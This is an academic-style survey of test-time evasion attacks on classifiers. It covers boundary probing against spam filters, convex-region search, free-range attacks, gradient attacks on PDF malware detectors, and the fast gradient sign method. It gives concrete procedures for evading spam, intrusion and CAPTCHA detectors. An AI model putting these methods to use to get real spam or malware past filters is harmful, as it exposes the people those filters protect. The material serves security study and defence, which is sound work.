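# Evasion attacks on classifiers at test time: probing, the fast gradient sign method, saliency maps and the Carlini and Wagner attacks

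## What a test-time attack is and how its success is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or pictures of handwritten digits into the ten digits. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples in a training phase and are then used on new inputs. An evasion attack takes place in that later phase. The attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters an input until the output is wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Interest grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) showed that image-recognition networks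 fail in the same way, often under changes too small for a person to see. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it while its true class stays the same. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation.

The usual first test case is a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives a list, x, of 784 numbers between 0 for black and 1 for white. The notation here follows *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The network's layers compute ten raw scores from x, one per digit, called logits and written Z(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, F(x), by raising e to the power of each logit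 and dividing each result by their total, so that the outputs sum to 1. The label, C(x), is the class with the largest probability.

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With logits of 20, 1 and 0, the first probability is within a hundred-millionth of 1. A small change to the image then still changes the logits but barely changes the probabilities, which matters for any attack that uses derivatives.

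Training uses a measure of error called the loss. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the first example above, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one for each adjustable quantity, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when only that quantity changes slightly. In training, the adjustable quantities are the network's weights, and the training algorithm shifts them to lower the loss. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) points out that early attacks on neural networks adapted this method. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the 784 pixels to find out which of them to brighten or darken.

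### Kinds of attack

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) contains one of the earliest classifications of attacks on learning systems. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, which labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion, and it classifies attacks on this system along three axes.

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by influence, specificity and security violation. Influence separates causative attacks, in which the adversary controls some of the training data and so shapes what the classifier learns, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and rely on probing the system or analysing it offline. Specificity is a matter of degree, ranging from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input or a small set of them, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern any input of a broad kind, such as any intrusion that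 gets through. Security violation describes the damage. An integrity attack makes intrusions pass as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes useless and its administrator may switch it off.

An adversary who needs to get one specific exploit past the detector, and tries variants of it against the finished system, is mounting an exploratory, targeted attack on integrity. If any exploit will do, the attack is indiscriminate instead of targeted. Evasion attacks are exploratory attacks on integrity. Barreno and colleagues had emphasized that exploratory attacks discover information about the learner. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) restated the taxonomy in plainer test-time terms, defining exploratory attacks as those that affect test data in order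 to evade detection.

In later work on neural networks, "targeted" refers to the output. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class (making this 3 come out as an 8, for example), and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Under the 2006 definition, both are targeted because both start from a particular image. The newer distinction disappears for a two-class spam filter, which has only one wrong answer to give. Papernot and colleagues list four attacker goals: lowering the classifier's confidence, causing any misclassification, producing some input, perhaps a meaningless pattern of speckles, that the network assigns to a chosen class, and pushing a specific existing input into a chosen class. Most later papers use "targeted attack" to mean the last of these.

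The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues keeps most of the old distinctions under new names. Causative attacks become poisoning attacks at the training stage, and evasion is classed as an integrity violation at the deployment stage. Attacks that extract information about the model or its training data, which Barreno and colleagues classed as exploratory, fall under a separate objective, privacy compromise. Availability attacks now also include those that slow a deployed system or increase its energy use. The taxonomy uses "targeted" both for poisoning attacks that change the predictions on a few selected inputs and for evasion attacks that steer an input to a selected class.

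### What the attacker knows

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little without a description of the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks for a threat model, which states the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, the claim is either impossible to disprove by experiment or trivially easy to disprove. Papernot and colleagues define five levels of adversary knowledge, ordered from the strongest adversary to the weakest.

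| Level | What the attacker has | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The training set, the training algorithm and loss, the network's layers and all its weights | White-box |
| Architecture | The layers and all the weights, without the training set | White-box in most attack papers |
| Training data | A surrogate dataset from the same distribution, with no knowledge of the network | Gray-box |
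| Oracle | The power to submit inputs of the attacker's choosing and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times | Black-box |
| Samples | A set of input-output pairs that somebody else chose | No settled name |

"Architecture" includes the weights here, though most engineers don't use the word that way. Papernot and colleagues compare the oracle level to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher, in which the codebreaker picks the messages to encrypt, and the samples level to a known-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker has only intercepted pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. With an oracle, the attacker can change one feature of an input, see how the output changes and adapt. An attacker with fixed samples can't do this, and Papernot and colleagues expect input-output pairs to be useful only in very large quantities.

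Papers differ on whether a "white-box" attacker must know the training data. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and classify an attack as gray-box if the attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Carlini and Wagner call their attacks white-box because the attacker knows the architecture and parameters. Most papers on gradient attacks use the term the same way, since computing a gradient with respect to the input requires nothing more. In NIST's terms, a black-box attack is score-based if the attacker receives confidence scores or logits, and decision-based if the attacker receives only the final label.

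Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption of full access as a test against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner add that it is realistic, because an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, and Carlini and Wagner restate it in general form. Given an image x and a wrong class t, find the perturbation δ that will

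minimise D(x, x + δ)

such that C(x + δ) = t, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

D is a measure of distance. The condition on C requires the network to give the chosen wrong label; for an untargeted attack it becomes C(x + δ) ≠ C\*(x), where C\*(x) is the correct label. The last condition keeps the result a valid image by limiting each pixel to the allowed brightness range. Stored images also allow only 256 brightness levels. The formula omits this restriction, so attackers round the pixel values afterwards.

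The true class does not appear in the problem. A large enough perturbation turns a 3 into a real 8, and the network is then right to classify it as an 8. Keeping the distance small is a rough way to ensure that a person would still see a 3. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance they use matches human perception perfectly. Small perturbations also matter less to some attackers. Sethi and Kantardzic note that an indiscriminate attacker, who will accept any input that gets past the classifier, has no reason to stay near a given starting point.

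Finding the smallest perturbation that works is infeasible for most networks of practical size. The label is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, so a downhill search may not end at the lowest point. Practical attacks therefore return a perturbation that works but may not be the smallest. Its size is an upper bound on the true minimum, and a stronger attack may later find a smaller one.

### Three distances

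Most papers use one of three measures of D. L0 counts the features that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

If an attacker changes a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), the perturbation is (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). Two pixels changed, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4. If the attacker had moved all four pixels by 0.25 instead, the L2 distance would again be 0.5, but L0 would rise to 4 and L-infinity would fall to 0.25. Which perturbation is smaller therefore depends on the measure, and a reader can infer little about the other distances from one of them.

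L2 distances are not directly comparable between datasets either, because they grow with the number of pixels. Besides MNIST, papers in this field often use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, while ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually in 1,000 classes. An MNIST image has 784 entries, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and an input to the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked has 268,203. Shifting every entry by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 in all three cases, but an L2 distance of 0.28 on MNIST, 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and about 5.2 on ImageNet. L0 distances for colour images can also be hard to compare, because some papers count a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, while others count each value separately.

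### Two ways of keeping score

Attacks come in two families, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls fixed-budget and minimum-norm, and the two are scored differently. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit on the perturbation, epsilon, and searches within it for the input that causes the greatest error. Its score is the success rate, the share of test inputs for which it finds a wrong label within the limit. Robust accuracy is the remaining share, which the model still classifies correctly. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation of each input that causes a misclassification, and its score is the mean or median size of those perturbations.

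Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five correctly classified images succeeds at L-infinity distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10. The median is 0.04 and the mean is 0.044. At an epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.031, two of the five distances fall within the limit, so the success rate is 40% and robust accuracy is 60%. Counting the distances within the limit gives the success rate at any other epsilon too. An attack that runs at one fixed epsilon needs a separate run for each value. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, works this way, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) had to run it at ten values of epsilon for each model and interpolate to trace a curve.

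Epsilon is usually set to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, and to 0.5 and 3.0 respectively under L2. These values are arbitrary, but they affect the result. When Scionis and colleagues varied epsilon beyond the conventional value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. One model can stay accurate under tiny perturbations and then fail abruptly as epsilon grows, while another starts with lower accuracy but declines slowly.

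Average distances mislead in a different way. An attack that fails on an input produces no distance, so the average covers only its successes. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, where the target was the hardest wrong class for each image, one variant of their attack succeeded on 18% of the inputs with a mean L2 distance of 2.93, while another succeeded on all of them with a mean of 6.03. Judged by mean distance alone, the first variant would look about twice as good.

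The result of a targeted attack also depends on which wrong class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report an average case, where the class is drawn at random, a best case, which uses the easiest class for each image, and a worst case, which uses the hardest. In their best case, an input that the model already misclassifies counts as a success at distance zero, so if a classifier is 80% accurate, the attack succeeds on 20% of the test set without changing the inputs.

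Both scores also depend on how thoroughly the attack searches. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model fails at that distance, but a weak attack may miss examples that exist, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high. Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and that earlier comparisons had often let one method use far more computation than another. Their benchmark gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the model. It also keeps the best adversarial example found during the search, whereas many existing implementations return only the last.

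## Probing a classifier that only accepts or rejects

Many deployed classifiers reveal only their decisions. A spam filter delivers or blocks a message, and a CAPTCHA server, designed to distinguish people from bots, accepts or rejects a visitor. An attacker with an ordinary account can submit inputs and observe the decisions, but each probe gives at most one bit of information.

An attacker who has one accepted input and one rejected input can still locate a point on the decision boundary with a few probes. The decision changes somewhere on the straight line between the two inputs. The attacker probes the midpoint and keeps whichever half of the line still has an accepted end and a rejected end, then repeats. If the boundary lies 30% of the way along from the accepted input, the classifier rejects the probe at 50%, accepts the one at 25%, and rejects those at 37.5% and 31.25%. After these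 four probes, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between 25% and 31.25%. Ten probes narrow the interval to 1/1,024 of the original distance, and 20 to about a millionth, regardless of the number of features. But the search finds only one crossing on one line, and a much smaller change in another direction might also have crossed the boundary.

### The cheapest way past a linear filter

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave the standard form to the question of how many probes an attacker needs to find an evading input with the lowest cost, or close to the lowest. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the spam message that would sell the most, and the cost measures how far another input departs from it. The cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the attacker minds that change. A spammer would give more weight to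 removing the product's name than to removing most other words. If all the weights are 1, the cost is the L1 distance. The attacker knows what the features are and starts with one accepted and one rejected input. An attack counts as efficient if the number of probes grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs.

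No attack is efficient against every classifier. If a filter accepts only two of all possible messages and the attacker already has one of them, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. Lowd and Meek therefore focused on linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and reject the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time were linear, including naive Bayes filters, which treat each word as a separate piece of evidence.

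When the features can take any numerical value, the attacker first turns the rejected input into the accepted one, a single feature at a time. At some step the decision flips, so the feature changed at that step must matter to the classifier. Lowd and Meek call the inputs just before and after the flip a sign witness, because comparing them shows whether the feature's weight is positive or negative. Sethi and Kantardzic give an example from email. If two messages differ only in the word "Sale" and the filter blocks only the one containing it, the spammer learns to disguise that word.

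The attacker then uses a binary search on the same feature to bring the input very close to the boundary. Next, the attacker moves that feature one unit further into the accepted region and measures how far each other feature, on its own, must move to make the classifier reject the input again. A feature that has to move two units has half the weight of the original one. Once the attacker knows the relative weights, they only need to change one feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost. For example, suppose the ideal input's total is 6 above the threshold, one feature has weight 2 and costs 1 per unit, and another has weight 3 and costs 2 per unit. Changing the first by three units costs 3 and changing the second by two units costs 4, so the first is the better choice. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost using polynomially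 many probes.

Email is harder to attack this way because a word is either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. Even so, if every change counts equally, an attacker can efficiently find a message that the filter accepts with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from the accepted legitimate message, treated as a heavily altered version of the spam, and works back towards the spam. It undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one new change, whenever the filter still accepts the result. If the current message has more than twice as many changes as the best possible message, then some change in the best message must do more to satisfy the filter than some pair of changes in the current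 one. The search can replace that pair with the single change, so it can't stop until it is within a factor of two of the minimum.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear classifiers, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters were strict enough to block 10% of the legitimate mail in the test set. The simulated attacker had a list of words that it could add to a message or remove from it, but did not know the filters' full set of almost 290,000 features. With a list of the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, the median successful attack on the maximum entropy filter changed 12 words and took about 10,000 probes. The naive Bayes filter required 34 changes and 25,000 probes. A dictionary of 23,000 words reduced the changes to 10 and 23 respectively,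 but raised the probes to 119,000 and 261,000, and one attack on the naive Bayes filter took almost 6.5 million.

More than half of the successful attacks made at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst made 50% more, well below the proven limit of 100%. These figures exclude attempts that never found a sign witness, which made up 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought that an attacker could make most of these succeed by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. They had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze, and expected that an attacker who used knowledge of email would need considerably fewer probes.

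Spammers were already using a cruder version of the idea, the good-word attack, which pads spam with words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports a separate finding by Lowd and Meek that passive attacks, which added random or common words to spam, were ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. A common word can be weak evidence of legitimate mail if it is also common in spam, but an attacker who sends test messages can use the filter's responses to find words that are stronger evidence.

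### From flat boundaries to convex regions

Estimating a linear classifier's weights reconstructs its whole boundary. Reconstructing a curved boundary can take a number of probes that grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that the attacker can often skip the reconstruction and search directly for an evading input that differs little from the one the attacker wants accepted. Their results apply when either the accepted region or the rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This includes linear classifiers, whose regions are both convex, and anomaly detectors that accept only inputs inside a sphere.

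Suppose the rejected region is convex. The inputs within L1 cost C of the attacker's ideal input form a diamond centred on it. The diamond has two corners for each feature, which the attacker reaches by raising or lowering that feature alone. If the classifier rejects every corner, convexity guarantees that it rejects everything inside the diamond, so every evading input has a cost above C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evading input with a cost of exactly C. With n features, 2n probes are therefore enough to tell whether C is too low, and a binary search over C can then approximate the lowest cost of evasion.

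The search keeps track of two costs: a lower bound, C⁺, at which the classifier still rejects everything, and an upper bound, C⁻, at which the attacker has an accepted input. Each round tests the geometric mean of the two. The number of rounds needed to bring them within a factor of 1 + g is

L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + g) ), rounded up.

For a filter with 57 features and starting bounds that differ by a factor of 1,024, getting within 10% of the minimum takes seven rounds of at most 114 probes each, or at most 798 probes in total.

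Nelson and colleagues improved on this by searching along one direction for about √L steps before checking the others. Each pass then either narrows the bounds substantially or eliminates at least one direction, and the number of probes grows in proportion to L + n√L instead of nL. Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers needs on the order of nL probes, so the newer algorithm needs fewer even for linear classifiers, at least when L is large.

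They also proved that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least n probes or L probes, whichever is larger. The proof constructs two classifiers that give identical answers to every probe but have no near-minimum-cost input in common. With fewer than n probes, all the rejected ones lie in a flat slice of the feature space. The rejected region could then be a large ball around the ideal input or a thin shape that covers the slice and bulges only slightly to either side. The attacker can evade the thin shape at low cost but the ball only at high cost, and can't tell which it is. The bound of L follows from a classifier whose answer to each probe leaves as much uncertainty as possible about the minimum cost.

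When the accepted region is the convex one, testing the corners no longer works, because the diamond may touch the accepted region partway along a face while all its corners lie outside. Nelson and colleagues adapted a method by Bertsimas and Vempala for this case. Starting from an accepted input, the attacker takes a random walk inside the accepted region to collect points spread evenly through it. If one of them lies in the diamond, this round of the search has succeeded. Otherwise the attacker cuts the region through the average of the sampled points, discards the side that can't contain anything closer to the diamond's center, and samples again. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume, so the attacker eventually finds a point in the diamond or concludes that there almost certainly isn't one. The number of probes grows roughly as n⁵, which counts as efficient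 in theory. But for 57 features, that is about 600 million probes before any constants or logarithmic factors, far too many to be practical against a mail server.

The choice of distance matters even more. In a longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), which appeared in a journal in 2012, they considered L2 distance with a convex rejected region. A ball has no corners to test. If the classifier rejects all 114 probes at distance 1 along the axes of a 57-feature space, convexity guarantees rejection only within a distance of 1/√57, or about 0.13. To guarantee more, the attacker must probe in many other directions, and the number required grows exponentially with n. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least

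( (1 + g)² / ((1 + g)² − 1) )^((n − 2)/2)

probes. With 57 features, this comes to about 8 × 10²⁰ for an answer within 10% of the minimum, and about 2,700 for an answer within a factor of two. The result covers the hardest convex regions and gives little protection to a linear classifier, since an attacker can estimate its weights and compute the smallest L2 change directly.

Nelson and colleagues are cautious about how well these attacks would work in practice. The answers may be noisy, and the attacker may know only some of the features. Each probe must also be an actual email or file, and it is generally difficult to construct one with the desired feature values. The analysis assumes that the classifier doesn't change during the attack, but a spam filter may retrain on new mail. The attacks also rely on a convex region, though Lowd reports on his research page that he and Stevens found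 similar weaknesses in 2013 in non-linear classifiers built from unions and intersections of half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Neural networks usually have no convex region to exploit, and researchers later attacked them by training substitute networks or by following the boundary in small steps.

### Attackers who will accept any way in

Sethi and Kantardzic studied indiscriminate attackers, who don't try to find the smallest change that evades the classifier. They argue that most earlier research assumes an attacker gives up if every evading input is far from the original malicious one. They found only one previous paper on attackers who would continue anyway, which called the strategy a free-range attack. They regard testing against such attacks as essential for understanding how vulnerable classifiers are in practice.

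Sethi and Kantardzic assume an attacker who knows the number, type and range of the features, but knows nothing about the type of classifier or its training data. The attacker aims to produce many accepted inputs that differ from one another, because a defender can easily block a repeated input. The attack has three phases, called Seed, Explore and Exploit. The attacker first obtains a starting input, then uses a limited number of probes to learn about the classifier, and finally generates a much larger batch of attack inputs without further feedback. Sethi and Kantardzic developed two attacks within this framework.

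**Anchor Points.** This attack starts from one accepted input. For each probe, the attacker picks a random member of the accepted set, adds random noise to its features and submits the result. If the classifier accepts it, it joins the set as another anchor point. In the experiments, where every feature ran from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the noise was

0.1 + 0.4 × (the share of probes accepted so far).

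The noise is 0.3 if the classifier has accepted half of the probes, rises to 0.46 if it has accepted 90%, and falls towards 0.1 if it has rejected nearly all of them. The attacker therefore searches farther from known successes when the classifier accepts more probes. To generate an attack input, the attacker picks two anchor points, adds a little noise to each (0.1 in the experiments), and chooses a random point on the line between the results. This last step comes from SMOTE, a method for creating extra training examples of a rare class.

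**Reverse Engineering.** The attacker needs a rejected input as well as an accepted one, and tries to learn where the boundary between them runs. Each probe starts from the midpoint between a random accepted input and a random rejected one, as in a binary search. Using only midpoints would keep the probes close to the lines between existing inputs, so the attacker also moves each probe sideways, in a random direction that the Gram-Schmidt process makes perpendicular to the line between the two inputs.

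In two dimensions, let the accepted input be (0.2, 0.4) and the rejected one (0.8, 0.4). The line between them is horizontal and its midpoint is (0.5, 0.4). If the random direction is (0.3, 0.5), removing the horizontal part leaves (0, 0.5). The attacker shortens this to a random length of up to 0.25, say 0.2, and probes (0.5, 0.6). The attacker then adds this point to the accepted or rejected set, depending on the classifier's answer, and can use it to define later midpoints. This spreads the probes along the boundary instead of bunching them around a single crossing.

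After the last probe, the attacker fits a linear classifier to all the answers. This surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can query it freely without the defender seeing the queries. The attacker explores the surrogate with the Anchor Points method, then generates attack inputs with more noise than before (0.5 instead of 0.1) and checks them against the surrogate.

### Results on ten datasets

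Sethi and Kantardzic tested both attacks on ten two-class datasets with between 8 and 61 features. Seven were standard machine-learning datasets on subjects such as credit, cancer and handwritten digits. The other three came from security: Spambase, which describes 4,600 emails by 57 features; KDD99, a collection of network connections labelled as normal or attacks; and a dataset of mouse movements for distinguishing people from bots in a CAPTCHA. In each run, the attacker made 1,000 probes and then generated 2,000 attack inputs. The success rate is the share of these attack inputs that the classifier accepted, averaged over 30 runs.

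Against a linear classifier, Anchor Points succeeded 97.7% of the time on average across the datasets, and Reverse Engineering 91.2%. Before the attack, the classifiers were between 72% and 100% accurate on ordinary data. Anchor Points succeeded so often partly because a linear classifier's accepted region is convex, so every blend of two accepted points is also accepted, and only the added noise can push an attack input over the boundary.

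The attacks also worked against most other types of classifier, including a model that Sethi and Kantardzic trained and queried through the Cloud Prediction API, a commercial service whose method Google did not disclose. The table gives the success rates on the three security datasets, with AP for Anchor Points and RE for Reverse Engineering.

| Defender's classifier | Spambase, AP | Spambase, RE | KDD99, AP | KDD99, RE | CAPTCHA, AP | CAPTCHA, RE |
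|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 71% | 99% | 93% | 99% | 97% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 48% | 84% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| Decision tree | 8% | 11% | 89% | 54% | 97% | 83% |
| Random forest of 50 trees | 99% | 98% | 92% | 27% | 93% | 89% |
| Google's prediction service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

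The attacks failed most clearly against the decision tree on Spambase. A decision tree classifies an input by testing individual features in sequence, and this one relied on only a few of them. Random noise alters all 57 features without regard to their importance, so the attacks tended to miss the ones that mattered. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, suggest that the generally lower success rates against trees could indicate resistance to attack, and call for further study. But the low success rate here may be due more to the attacks than to the tree. A classifier that depends on a few features should be an easy target for a search that varies one feature at a time, as Lowd and Meek's does.

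Reverse Engineering's results varied more from run to run. Its success rate against the linear Spambase filter averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute the low average to the attack drawing its random values from the whole range between 0 and 1, while most emails have values near zero on many of the features. On the three datasets where the attack had done worst against the linear classifier (Spambase, a credit dataset and one on theorem proving), increasing the number of probes to around 1,500 raised the success rate to about 85%, after which it levelled off.

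They also tested whether a blacklist could stop the attacks. The simulated defender stored the first 2,000 attack inputs and blocked anything within an L2 distance of 0.1 × √n of one of them, where n is the number of features. For the 57 features of Spambase, that distance is about 0.75. The attacker, unaware of the blacklist, generated 2,000 more inputs from the same information. The blacklist stopped 45% of the Anchor Points inputs on average, but none of the Reverse Engineering inputs on eight of the ten datasets. Widening the blocked area would have caught more attacks but would also have blocked more legitimate inputs.

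The difference reflects how far apart the inputs lie. In the attacks on the linear Spambase filter, the average distance from an input to its five nearest neighbours was 0.96 for Anchor Points and 2.04 for Reverse Engineering. However, an attacker could evade this blacklist without any knowledge of the boundary. Two random points in a 57-dimensional unit cube are typically about 3.1 apart, so the blacklist would also miss nearly all randomly scattered inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic present the test as an illustration of why diversity matters, not as an evaluation of a complete defence.

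### How much the probing contributed

The success rates look less impressive given how easily the attacks found their starting points. Sethi and Kantardzic drew random points from the feature space until the classifier accepted one. This took no more than about 50 tries on average for any dataset, and only three to seven for six of the ten. When Anchor Points then explored around its accepted starting point, the linear classifiers accepted at least half of the noisy probes on every dataset, and 99% on two of them. The classifiers therefore accepted much of the feature space before the attacker had learned anything. Sethi and Kantardzic don't report the success rate of 2,000 random points generated without any probing, so it's unclear how much of the 97.7% or the 91.2% is due to the attacks.

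On Spambase, the surrogate for Google's model classified only 48.1% of the original emails correctly, about as well as tossing a coin, but all of the attack inputs based on it succeeded. On the Qsar chemistry dataset, attacks based on a surrogate with 42% accuracy succeeded 99% of the time against the linear classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that a rough approximation of the boundary is enough for an attacker who only needs to find accepted inputs. That may be right, but even a useless surrogate would appear to succeed if the classifier accepted nearly everything in the part of the space where the attack inputs fell.

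A second problem is that the success rate counts every attack input the classifier accepts, whether or not it would help the attacker. A random list of 57 feature values may not match any email a person could write, let alone one that advertises a product, and a list of network measurements may not correspond to a working intrusion. This objection applies especially to Anchor Points, because it begins with an accepted input and stays near other accepted inputs. If some of its outputs describe harmless messages, the filter is right to accept them, and they are not adversarial examples. For the seven datasets from outside security, it is hard to say what would count as a malicious input.

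The experiments give a good reason to distrust test accuracy as a measure of security. A classifier can sort nearly all real emails correctly and still accept large regions of the feature space that contain no real emails, since ordinary test data never reaches those regions. To exploit them, a spammer has to find a message that lands there and still works as an advertisement. Lowd and Meek's experiment comes closer to testing whether this is possible, because it measured how many words an attacker had to change in a particular spam message. Changing a dozen words may well leave the sales pitch intact, but finding those words took about ten times as many probes as Sethi and Kantardzic allowed.

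## The fast gradient sign method and its iterated forms

Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers needed thousands of probes to find out which words affected a filter's decisions. An attacker who has the classifier, or a good copy of it, can find this out in a single calculation by taking the gradient of the classifier's score.

### Descending on the classifier's score

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2013, describes an attack built on this idea that works on any classifier whose score has a gradient. Let s(x) be the score of a malware detector, positive for files it labels malicious and negative for files it labels legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious file and lowers s(x) as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. If the attacker stopped as soon as the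 score dropped below zero, the defender could catch the file by adjusting the threshold slightly.

Following the gradient downhill can lead nowhere useful. Training constrains the score only where there are training examples. Far from them the score may be flat, and the search can get stuck there with the file still on the malicious side. Biggio and colleagues' remedy is to pull the file towards known legitimate ones. The attacker minimises

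F(x) = s(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate samples, xᵢ. The function k is largest when x coincides with xᵢ and fades with distance, at a rate set by h. The number λ fixes how much this mimicry term counts. At each step the attacker moves a fixed distance in the direction that lowers F fastest. If this takes the file past the distance limit, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. The search ends when F stops falling.

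A demonstration on MNIST altered an image of a 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7. Without the mimicry term, the altered image hardly resembled a 7 but still fooled the classifier. With λ set to 10, the score fell more slowly and the image came to look like a blend of a 3 and a 7. It is doubtful that the blend counts as an adversarial example, since a person might no longer be sure it is a 3.

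The main experiments used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, each represented by its counts of about 100 structural keywords. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. The detectors' thresholds allowed them to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. One detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past it. An attacker with only 100 sample files, labelled by the detector, did nearly as well by training a surrogate classifier on them and attacking that.

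Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Their scores were nearly flat around most of the malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps. Once Biggio and colleagues switched on the mimicry term, the attack had a direction to follow and evaded the networks far more often. The networks had seemed resistant because of a weakness in the attack. This is an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this line of work with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time.

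### A single step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It reduces the search for an adversarial example to one step, which computes a single gradient. Szegedy's earlier method solved a computationally intensive optimisation problem for every image.

Write J(x, y) for the loss when the network receives input x and the correct class is y. If the perturbation η is small, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

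J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to feature i. The attacker wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible while no feature changes by more than epsilon (ε). The permitted inputs form a box around x. Each feature has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can deal with the features one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the feature by the full ε. If it is negative, the best choice is to lower it by ε. Together these choices give

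η = ε × sign(∇J(x, y)),

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the input and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. The predicted increase in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ.

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.01, 2, −0.3) and ε is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and the predicted increase in the loss is 0.281. The second feature moves as far as the third, although its derivative is 200 times smaller, because the L-infinity distance counts only the largest change to any feature. If the limit applied to the L2 distance, the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient, and most of the change would fall on the third feature. FGSM uses the sign because it limits the L-infinity distance. Using the sign also makes the size of the gradient irrelevant, so FGSM can work on a very confident network as long as the computer doesn't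 round the derivatives to zero.

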